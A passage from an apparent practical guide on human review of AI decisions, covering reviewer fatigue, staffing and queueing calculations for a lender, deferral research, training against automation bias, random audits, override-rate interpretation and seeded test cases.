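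The trial included 360 readers and 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, but the result is precise enough to make a gain that large unlikely. Recalls and disagreements between readers also hardly changed.

Mammogram readers seemed to improve within a batch. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn’t decline over time* reports that as they read about 40 mammograms, they called back fewer women without finding fewer cancers. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* says the researchers suggested that batches of up to 60 are probably beneficial.

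This is strong evidence against a sharp decline in the first half hour or so, roughly how long a typical batch of 35 mammograms takes. It provides little evidence about the seventh hour of a shift. The readers were also unusually practised, as each had to read at least 5,000 cases a year and audit their own results. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden some of the benefit of a fresh look. Cancer was equally rare in both groups, so the trial doesn't contradict the findings about rarity.

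An organisation can look for fatigue in its own records by comparing catch rates early and late in the day. It should assign cases to times of day at random, because reviewers who save difficult cases for the afternoon will appear to get worse.

### How many people do 300 cases need?

The lender from the earlier examples wants to review 300 refusals a day at an average of ten minutes each, which adds up to 50 hours of work. If n is the number of cases, t the hours per case, H the hours a day each person has for reviews, and u the share of those hours they spend on a case, the lender needs

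nt / (Hu)

people, rounded up. The share u is called occupancy. An eight-hour day might leave six hours for reviews after breaks, meetings, training and other duties. At 85% occupancy, each officer spends 5.1 of those hours on cases, so the lender needs 50/5.1 = 9.8, or 10 people. Each reviews about 30 refusals a day.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Occupancy | 5 minutes per case | 10 minutes per case | 15 minutes per case |
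|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 people | 12 people | 18 people |
| 85% | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people |
| 95% | 5 people | 9 people | 14 people |

This is the number of officers needed at work each day. If officers are away 15% of the time because of holidays and illness, the lender has to employ 12 to have about 10 present on an average day.

The same calculation explains the shortage in the earlier example, where the lender could review only 180 refusals a day, roughly the capacity of six officers. A seventh officer would review 30 more, each worth £28.40 after paying for the ten minutes of review, or £852 a day. But the lender pays for all eight hours of the officer's day, and only five are spent on cases. At £1 a minute, the other three hours cost £180, which leaves a gain of about £670 a day.

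### Why reviewers need some spare time

Officers need the unused 15%, which a manager may see as waste, because cases don't arrive evenly. An officer can't use a quiet half hour on Monday to review a case that arrives on Tuesday.

Queueing theory shows how much this matters. Suppose cases arrive at random, one officer reviews them in order, and review times vary randomly around their average. (In the standard model, most reviews are fairly short and a few are very long.) If ρ is occupancy, the average wait before a review starts is

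ρ / (1 − ρ)

times the average length of a review. At 85% occupancy that is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 review times. At 95% it is 19. The officer gets through only 12% more cases, but each one waits more than three times as long. At 100% the queue has no stable length and keeps growing.

Officers who share one queue do much better, because a long case holds up only one of them. The table uses the same assumptions and ten-minute reviews:

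| Occupancy | Average wait with one officer | Average wait with ten officers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23 minutes | under 1 minute |
| 85% | 57 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 990 minutes | 96 minutes |

A shared queue works this well only if any officer can take any case. Assigning cases by skill, as in the fraud experiments, may improve decisions but divides the team into smaller queues with longer waits.

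How much spare time a team needs depends on how long its cases can wait. A refused loan applicant can usually wait until the next day, so the lender's team could run at 95% of capacity on ordinary days. A bank that is holding a customer's payment needs more spare time because it has to review the case sooner.

The lender still needs spare reviewing time for busy weeks. If the AI flags 400 refusals a day instead of 300 for five days, ten officers will end the week 200 cases behind, because they can review only 360 a day even if they work without any gaps. Once the AI is back to flagging 300 a day, they can clear the backlog in just over three days. Nine officers can review at most 324 a day, so they would end the same week 380 cases behind and need about 16 working days to catch up, almost five times as long.

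### Adjusting deferral to the queue or the reviewer

Most systems that decide when to pass a case to a person use the same cut-off all day. In three papers from 2026, the cut-off changes with the reviewers' workload.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, count the delay to every case behind a review as part of that review's burden. Their system passes a case to a person only if the expected harm from an AI error is greater than the total burden of reviewing it. As the queue grows, the delay adds more to that burden, so the system passes on fewer cases. If the AI becomes less reliable, the expected harm from errors rises, so it passes on more.

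These two adjustments conflict when the AI fails, because that is when reviewers have the most work and the organisation needs them most. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain limit no cut-off works, because either too many errors get through or the queue grows forever. An organisation past that limit needs more reviewers or a better AI.

The model assumes random arrivals and a controller that always has accurate information about the AI's current reliability. The second assumption is strong, since organisations often discover that an AI has deteriorated only after many errors. The model also leaves out the consequences of reviewers' own mistakes.

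Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, drop the assumption that the system knows the AI's accuracy. Their method learns how often the AI is right at each confidence level from the reviews people complete. It passes a case to a person if the AI's accuracy at that level is below

1 − M/C

where C is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of one more review, including the delay it adds. With a wrong refusal costing £2,000, an M of £20 sends everything below 99% accuracy to a person. If a long queue raises M to £200, the cut-off falls to 90%.

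The method learns only from cases that people review. If it overestimated the AI's accuracy at one confidence level, it would stop sending those cases to people, and the error would go uncorrected. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. In their tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account helped considerably when experts were slow.

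The paper assumes that experts are always right, which is not true of any real team. It also limits the length of the queue, and when the queue is full, the AI's answer stands. That may be fine for a customer-service question, but in Britain or the EU, it would turn a loan refusal that a person was supposed to decide into a solely automated one. A US health insurer that must have a clinician decide a denial couldn't let the AI's denial stand.

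Zhang and colleagues assign cases based on the reviewer's fatigue rather than the queue. They model a reviewer whose accuracy rises with practice, then falls as they review more cases. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% and then drops towards 70%. The system learns to send difficult cases to the reviewer early on and leave more of them to the AI as the reviewer tires. It was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images.

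However, the reviewers were simulated, and the shape of the curve came from psychological research, not from records of people doing this work. In the model, every case is equally tiring and reviewers don't recover until the next session. The smear-screening profession insists on breaks, which suggests that reviewers can recover sooner. The English mammography readers didn't follow such a curve within their batches either. An organisation should check that its own reviewers tire in this way before letting software act on the idea.

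This system may also be unfair, because an applicant whose difficult case arrives at ten in the morning gets a human decision, while one with an identical case at five may get the AI's. Giving the reviewer a break or ending the shift would protect both applicants.

### When the queue overflows

Sooner or later, more cases will arrive than reviewers can handle. The organisation should decide in advance what to do when that happens, because otherwise reviewers will keep up by spending less time on each case.

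Shortening reviews to fit in more cases is usually a poor use of time. In the previous section's example, a ten-minute review in the 4% group gains the lender £28.40, while a five-minute review gains £11.00. Two five-minute reviews gain £22.00, which is less than the lender gains by spending ten minutes on one case and leaving the other waiting. In the 30% group, two five-minute reviews would gain more than one ten-minute review, but the lender reviews those 50 cases first and always has time for them, so the cases left over at the end of the day come from the 4% group.

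When reviewers rush, the records still show only that a person reviewed every case, and managers go on assuming that officers catch 60% of errors when the true figure may have fallen to 35%. A manager who shortens reviews in an emergency should record that, and someone should check those cases again later, as laboratories must when a cytotechnologist goes over the limit.

Delay is the simplest alternative if the decision hasn't taken effect and waiting won't seriously harm the person affected. The lender should review the riskiest and most urgent cases first, tell applicants about the delay, and set a maximum waiting time. Without a maximum, lower-priority cases may never be reviewed because riskier ones keep arriving.

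Extra staff can help with a longer surge, but only if they already know the work. The lender could train people in other departments and have them review a few cases each month. Overtime is a weaker solution because it gives the extra cases to people who have already reviewed all day.

If the overflow continues, the organisation should use the AI for less. This won't always reduce the workload, because people may then have to make those decisions themselves. It works best where the AI created the work. An insurer short of reviewers could go back to paying small claims unchecked, as Cigna did before it had its software. A hospital could switch off an optional alert, and a lender could pause online applications for the type of loan that produces most of the flagged refusals until its officers catch up.

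## What training do reviewers need?

Reviewers need to be good at making the decision themselves and to practise on the actual AI system, with feedback on each case. A general course about AI may not be enough, because doctors who had taken one still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. In experiments, people caught more errors if the machine had sometimes failed during practice. Most of those experiments involved students and simulated machines, so a bank or hospital should test whether its own training works.

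### Four skills

Besides knowing how to make the decision without AI, a reviewer should be able to:

- Read a score as a probability. A well-calibrated confidence score of 96% means that about 4 in 100 such outputs are wrong.
- Know where the model fails. The AI in the loan example averages several months' pay, so it misjudges people whose income has just changed.
- Recognise a case outside the AI's intended use, such as a child's X-ray sent to software built for adults. The AI may still give an answer, and a confident one.
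- Justify an override. "The June payslip shows £2,090 and the AI used £1,310" gives a colleague something to check, while "I disagree" doesn't.

### How often is an alert right?

Training should include one calculation, because a model that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fraud model catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest payments, and 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. For every 100,000 payments, the results are:

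| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts, or about 4%, are right. An analyst who thinks an alert has a 90% chance of being right will block far too many honest payments. Dismissing the alerts would also be a mistake, because 1 in 23 flagged payments is fraudulent, compared with about 1 in 9,800 of the payments the model didn't flag.

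The share of alerts that are right depends on how common fraud is. Among large payments from new devices, perhaps 1 in 50 is fraudulent. If the model caught the same percentage of fraudulent payments and wrongly flagged the same percentage of legitimate ones in this group, about 48% of its alerts would be right. Reviewers should therefore repeat the calculation for each main type of alert, using their own organisation's figures.

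### Doctors who had taken an AI course

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

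Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

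The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of general training. It doesn't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. Doctors who hadn't taken the course might have done even worse.

A follow-up trial suggests that an on-screen warning can improve on training alone. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice.

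The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic lights. The lights may also work less well on real mistakes than on planted ones, because different language models can make the same mistake and would then give it a green light.

Skill at the task itself seems to offer some protection against being misled by AI. In the X-ray experiment by Rainey and colleagues, students' accuracy fell by 9.6% when the AI was wrong, compared with 4.3% for qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists on written breast-imaging cases and found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among the more senior trainees. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable, and recommends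 teaching them about AI's limits early.

These comparisons don't prove that teaching someone the job will have the same effect, because experienced staff differ from beginners in other ways. For example, the radiographers also trusted AI less than the students did. And even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions.

### Practising with a machine that fails

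Researchers in Berlin studied this long before language models, using a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The operator could check both against the life-support system's readings.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 24 engineering students that the diagnostic aid might fail. Half of them practised with an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the other half with an aid that never failed. In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had received only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures.

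At the second missed alarm, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed the fault). The first group had apparently learned from a single missed alarm what the warning hadn't taught them. It is much better for reviewers to have that experience in training than while reviewing a real patient's or borrower's case.

However, the lesson didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same team, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more carefully, but were no more alert for missing alarms.

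Practice should therefore include every important kind of mistake the AI makes, especially omissions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos and disagreed with 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the planted false negatives.

A larger Berlin experiment, *Misuse of automation* (2010) by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, tested whether 88 students would follow an aid's wrong diagnoses. The researchers again told everyone to check the aid's diagnoses. At the end of the session, 20.4% of students who had never seen the aid fail followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail once at the start.

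Even 20.4% is far below the 74% in the earlier experiment. One reason may be that these students first had to pass a 45-minute test on finding faults without the aid, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A trainer can catch this habit by asking a reviewer what a document contained.

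The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some students still made mistakes after seeing the aid fail. But a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% is worthwhile. The longest sessions took about two hours, so the experiments can't show how long the benefit lasts. Students' trust in the aid had already begun to recover by then.

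### Feedback on each case

Seeing an AI make mistakes helps people only if they find out that the AI was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people to answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI and then reconsider their answers. On the first four questions, the AI always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others.

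People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. People who got no feedback didn't learn which AI to trust, and the unhelpful one persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

These were extreme cases, and the participants in the first experiment were students. But many reviewers, such as loan officers who uphold refusals, also work without feedback, so years of reviewing may not teach them when the AI is wrong. Training has to give them that feedback, using past cases whose outcomes the organisation knows or that several experts have judged.

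*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which feedback on right and wrong answers failed to make people's confidence match their accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. At the start, they were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers expressed at least 90% certainty.

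The novices then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and later took a test without it. The novices' calibration error fell by about a third in the group that saw cautious probabilities, which understated the AI's accuracy. It didn't fall among those who saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, or among those who saw only the AI's verdict.

The cautious display made people less overconfident but not clearly better at telling the cells apart. Reviewers shouldn't see it at work, because a score that understates the AI's accuracy would encourage unnecessary overrides. An organisation could try it in training, or show reviewers their own record, such as how often they were right when they felt 90% sure. Building that record often takes 100 or more practice cases per person.

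### Teaching where the AI is weak

Reviewers could also learn an AI's weaknesses directly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding out what to teach them. The researchers recorded how people decided alone and when those people chose to rely on the AI. Software then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in plain words.

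For the lender, one of these rules might be "if the applicant's income changed in the last three months, work out the income yourself". Teaching people such rules raised their accuracy by 5.2% when they looked for traffic lights in blurry images with an AI's help, but it had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions. Showing people the rules' advice during the multiple-choice task, without teaching them the rules first, made them less accurate.

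In the team's previous study, participants had to work out the AI's weaknesses from examples. Only half described them correctly, and those people performed significantly better than the rest. Trainers should therefore check that reviewers understand the AI's weaknesses by asking reviewers to describe them in their own words.

The evidence favours practice on the actual system over a general AI course, although none of these experiments compared the two and most of the participants weren't professionals. Warnings alone were much less effective than experience of failures, and people needed feedback to learn whether to trust an AI. A general course can explain probabilities and why AI makes mistakes, but it can't teach loan officers what the model they use gets wrong.

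### Do reviewers lose their own skills?

Reviewers who rely on AI for years may become worse at judging cases without it. They would then be less able to notice its mistakes or to take over when it breaks down. The best evidence is mixed and comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out possible growths on the screen.

Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. That is a large drop, but the study only compared the two periods, so different patients or a seasonal change could explain some of it.

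Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
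| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a significant loss of skill. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points, so a smaller loss than the Polish one remains possible. The AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, and perhaps people who don't rely on a tool lose little skill when it is taken away.

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate was still higher after they stopped using it, at 36.3%, but the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. So there is little evidence here that using AI teaches people to do the job without it.

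For new staff, the bigger danger may be that they never learn to judge cases alone. *Radiology AI training and assessment* lists as an open question whether trainee radiologists should have AI from the start of their training. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible for new reviewers to start without AI and for everyone to keep making some decisions without it.

This need not add much work, because the lender may already be asking officers to judge a random tenth of cases before seeing the AI's answer. An officer who reviews 30 cases a day would make about 180 of these unaided decisions every three months. If the officer is right about 90% of the time, that is enough to measure their unaided accuracy to within about four percentage points, provided the lender can establish the right answers.

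### What the rules ask

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to teach their staff about AI since 2 February 2025. At first, they had to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the new text specifies that they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out both versions.

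The duty covers AI in every sector, and contractors as well as employees. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law requires neither a standard course nor a certificate. The regulator still advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. In its guidance on the original wording, the European Commission said just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

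A general course could therefore satisfy Article 4 and still leave reviewers unprepared. Article 26 sets a stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, but it won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) proposes that organisations assess these people's competence at least once a year and whenever the system changes. It advises against a certificate for now, because there is no validated test to base one on and it could become a box-ticking exercise.

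The Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own data protection rules, gives a more practical list in ADGM's *Data subject rights* (2025). Reviewers should learn to:

- understand AI and its limitations
- identify situations where the system could be misleading or wrong, and explain why
- be suitably sceptical of its output and know how often it might be wrong
- understand how their own expertise complements the system
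- give a meaningful explanation when they reject its output, and know when to refer a case to someone else.

This list comes close to the four skills above, and Britain's ICO similarly expects reviewers to be trained in a system's limitations and risks. Its weak point is the last item, which has reviewers explain their decision only when they reject the AI's answer. Reviewers should also learn to give a short reason for accepting it.

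### A syllabus for loan officers

The lender could use the following course, with past applications as practice cases. The hours are estimates.

| Part | What officers do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The decision itself | Decide 30 applications without AI and discuss them with a senior officer | 8 |
| Scores and alerts | Work out how often the AI is right at each confidence level, using the lender's own figures | 2 |
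| Weaknesses and intended use | Study examples, then describe the AI's weak spots from memory | 3 |
| Practice on the real screen | Review 60 cases, half with AI errors, and see the right answer after each | 12 |
| Reasons and referrals | Write reasons for accepting and overriding, and decide which cases to pass on | 2 |
| A normal day | Review 30 cases with the usual error rate | 5 |

Half of the practice cases contain errors because 60 ordinary cases with a 4% error rate would contain only two or three. The errors should include misread figures, missing evidence, wrong approvals and applicants the model wasn't built for. The last part of the training matters because officers who have just seen 30 errors in 60 cases may start to overturn correct refusals.

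### An entry test

Before reviewing real applications, each officer judges 90 past cases they haven't seen before, using the normal screen and getting no feedback. The AI is wrong in 30 of these cases. To pass, the officer must correct at least 15 of the errors and wrongly change no more than 3 of the 60 correct outputs.

Chance will affect some results. An officer with a true catch rate of 60% has about a 90% chance of correcting enough errors, while one with a catch rate of 35% has about a 7% chance. An officer who wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs will almost always stay within the limit of 3, but one who changes 10% has a 14% chance of staying within it. Officers who narrowly fail should practise more and try again with different cases.

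The test should also ask for the fraud calculation with new numbers, and a senior officer should read the reasons for ten of the decisions. Passing is only a minimum. People catch fewer errors when errors are rare, so the lender will still need seeded cases to test officers at work.

At ten minutes a case, the test takes 15 hours, which brings the course and test to 47 hours. At £1 a minute, that costs £2,820 for each officer, plus the trainers' time. If the training raised an officer's catch rate from 50% to 60%, and 4% of the refusals reviewed were wrong, each review would prevent another £8 of losses on average. Those savings would cover the £2,820 after about 350 reviews, or 12 working days.

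### When to train again

No experiment described here shows how often reviewers need refresher training, so the intervals in this schedule are a starting point. The lender should shorten them if catch rates fall between sessions.

| When | What officers do |
|---|---|
| Every day | Judge about three cases before seeing the AI's answer |
| Every three months | Practise for two hours on recent AI errors, with feedback |
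| Every year, or after six months away | Take the entry test with new cases |
| Before an update that changes the AI's answers | Practise on 20 cases where the old and new versions disagree |
| Before a new model or a new type of applicant | Repeat the parts on weaknesses and practice, then take the entry test |

To prepare for an update, the lender can run the old and new versions on the last 1,000 applications and have senior officers judge the ones where the answers differ. These cases are a much better guide to what has changed than the developer's release notes.

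Officers also need to know which old weaknesses an update has fixed. If the new version handles recent changes in income correctly, officers who still expect it to get them wrong will overturn correct refusals. The lender should tell officers about the fix before the update and remove the old warning from the screen on the day the new version goes into use.

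## How can missed errors be found?

An AI's errors can go unnoticed when nobody reviews a case or when a reviewer accepts a wrong output. Random audits are the basic tool for finding errors in unreviewed cases. Organisations can find the errors that reviewers accepted by using seeded cases, blind second reviews and later outcomes. The number of overrides is the easiest figure to collect, but it means little unless the organisation also knows how often the AI is wrong.

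### Auditing cases that nobody reviewed

The lender from the earlier examples doesn't review the AI's 700 most confident refusals each day. If a fault raised the error rate among these refusals from 0.5% to 3%, the officers' records would look the same. Retraining the AI on the officers' corrections wouldn't fix the fault, because none of the corrections would come from these refusals.

In a random audit, the lender picks some of these unreviewed refusals by chance and asks someone to judge them. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is

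(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. So if an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the lender can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so an audit of 3,000 cases with no errors would put the limit at about 0.1%.

An audit that does find errors needs more cases to support the same conclusion:

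| Errors found | Cases needed to put the error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The lender should set the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, that result will be less certain than the table suggests.

The number of cases an organisation needs to audit hardly depends on how many decisions it makes. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million decisions as for 10,000, so a small clinic has to audit a much larger share of its decisions than a national insurer does.

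The rule also depends on auditors noticing every error. If they catch only 60%, the lender needs 500 clean cases instead of 300. Auditors should therefore get more time than ordinary reviewers and shouldn't see the AI's answer. The lender could have two officers judge each audited refusal independently, with a third settling disagreements. At 15 refusals a day and ten minutes per judgement, this takes about five hours a day, roughly what one officer can do, and produces 300 audited cases every four weeks.

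### When errors are very rare

Random audits are bad at finding very rare errors. The fraud model in the training section missed 10 frauds among 97,912 payments it didn't flag. An audit of 300 of those payments would have only a 3% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, the bank would need to check about 25,300. It makes more sense to focus on cases where errors are most likely, while still checking some purely at random in case the bank is wrong about which cases those are.

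In American cervical-screening laboratories, a second person must rescreen at least 10% of the smears that each cytotechnologist calls negative before the laboratory reports the results, according to PathologyOutlines. Federal rules require the sample to include both randomly selected smears and smears from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The first screeners shouldn't know which slides the laboratory will choose.

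Because the check comes before the report, a patient whose slide is in the sample gets the corrected result. But if the laboratory chose slides purely at random, rescreening 10% of them would find at most about 10% of the missed abnormalities. The laboratory can use the check to measure how well its staff are working, but the check protects only a minority of patients.

A single miss can also prompt a wider search. When UnityPoint Health Methodist, an American hospital, finds a missed abnormality, it rescreens 25% of the smears that the same cytotechnologist screened that day, half from before the missed slide and half from after it. This is a good policy if misses cluster, for instance because someone was tired or distracted.

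An organisation that checks risky cases more often needs to weight each group's error rate by the group's size when it estimates the overall rate. Suppose the lender splits its 700 unreviewed refusals into the 100 closest to the review threshold and the other 600, and audits 150 from each group over several weeks. It finds 3 errors in the first sample (2%) and 1 in the second (0.67%). The weighted rate is 0.86%. A simple average would give 1.3%, which is too high because the riskier group makes up only a seventh of the refusals.

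### Testing just below the alert threshold

Banks run a similar check on their money-laundering alerts, which Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* calls below-the-line testing. If the software flags weekly cash deposits above $8,000, for example, the bank temporarily lowers the threshold to $6,000 and has analysts investigate a sample of the extra cases. If many are suspicious, the $8,000 threshold is too high.

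U.S. Bank ran these tests and ignored the results, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, 2018). Between 2009 and 2014, the bank limited the number of alerts based on its staffing. Its tests regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of the tested transactions to the authorities, and sometimes as many as 80%. Employees repeatedly asked for more staff and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead. Its parent company accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $528 million.

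The Justice Department said the bank had only 32 money-laundering investigators when it held more than $340 billion in assets. When the bank later reanalysed six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports.

Below-threshold tests can find only what the software measures. U.S. Bank also handled Western Union transfers for people who weren't its customers, and its monitoring systems didn't cover those transfers, so no change of threshold would have revealed them. A bank needs some random checks across all its transactions, including any that bypass the software.

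### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Suppose reviewers override 1% of an AI's outputs. That could mean almost anything:

| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |

A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell these three teams apart. The reviewers in the first row make no mistakes, those in the second miss nine errors out of ten, and those in the third only introduce errors.

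The figure becomes useful alongside an independent measure of the AI's errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing the two, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing. The comparison also puts a ceiling on the catch rate, because reviewers can't have corrected more errors than they made overrides:

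catch rate ≤ override rate / AI error rate

About 8.3% of the refusals that the lender's officers review are wrong. Officers who catch 60% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct refusals will override about 6.8% of the refusals they review. If the override rate fell to 2% while the AI's error rate stayed the same, the officers could catch at most 24% of the errors.

Data Protection Report summarises a blog post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, which said that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The post also said that reviewers need to feel sure they won't be penalised for overriding the AI. But an override target would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs.

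### How banks tracked overrides of credit scores

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) recommended that banks calculate two override rates. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off score whom staff refused. If staff refuse 30 of 600 such applicants, it is 5%. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom staff approved. If staff approve 12 of 400, it is 3%. A combined rate of 4.2% would not show whether staff were stricter or more lenient than the model.

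The OCC also told banks to record the reason for each override and to track how the overrides turned out. It distinguished overrides based on bank policy, information the model didn't have, and intuition. A bank that did this could learn, for example, that borrowers approved because of large savings repaid as well as people who passed the cut-off, while those approved on a "gut feeling" often defaulted.

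Some banks sent applicants with middling scores, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and left them out of the override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted banks to use the upper score, 210, as the cut-off for override analysis. Otherwise a bank would have no measure of how well people decided the marginal cases, where it relied on them most. An organisation that sends an AI's uncertain cases to reviewers would have the same problem if it left those cases out of its override figures.

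Overrides can also be discriminatory. OCC examiners compared low-scoring applicants whom staff had approved with applicants from legally protected groups who had similar scores but were refused.

In 1997, the OCC worried mainly that too many overrides would defeat the purpose of using a model, but with today's AI systems too few can be just as worrying. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on 17 April 2026, when regulators issued new model guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the new text no longer discusses override analysis in detail, and that the regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on money-laundering models without replacing it. The Federal Reserve still describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as part of validation. Banks can still use the 1997 definitions, which remain a good starting point.

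### Seeded cases at airport security

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly only if it knows which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant some wrong ones. Airports have long done this with baggage scanners. Software called threat image projection adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the security officer presses the button for a suspected threat, the system reveals at once whether it planted the item. The officer then looks at the bag again without the false image, so the test doesn't let a real threat through.

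Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. The table shows how many tests each officer needed within six months:

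| Reliability | Suitable for | Tests needed, four-year average | Tests needed, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, first indications | 125 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about individuals (minimum) | 214 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about individuals (ideal) | 481 | 728 |

No officer took as many as 728 tests in the last six months. The number needed rose because officers were catching more of the planted items, which left smaller differences between officers. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

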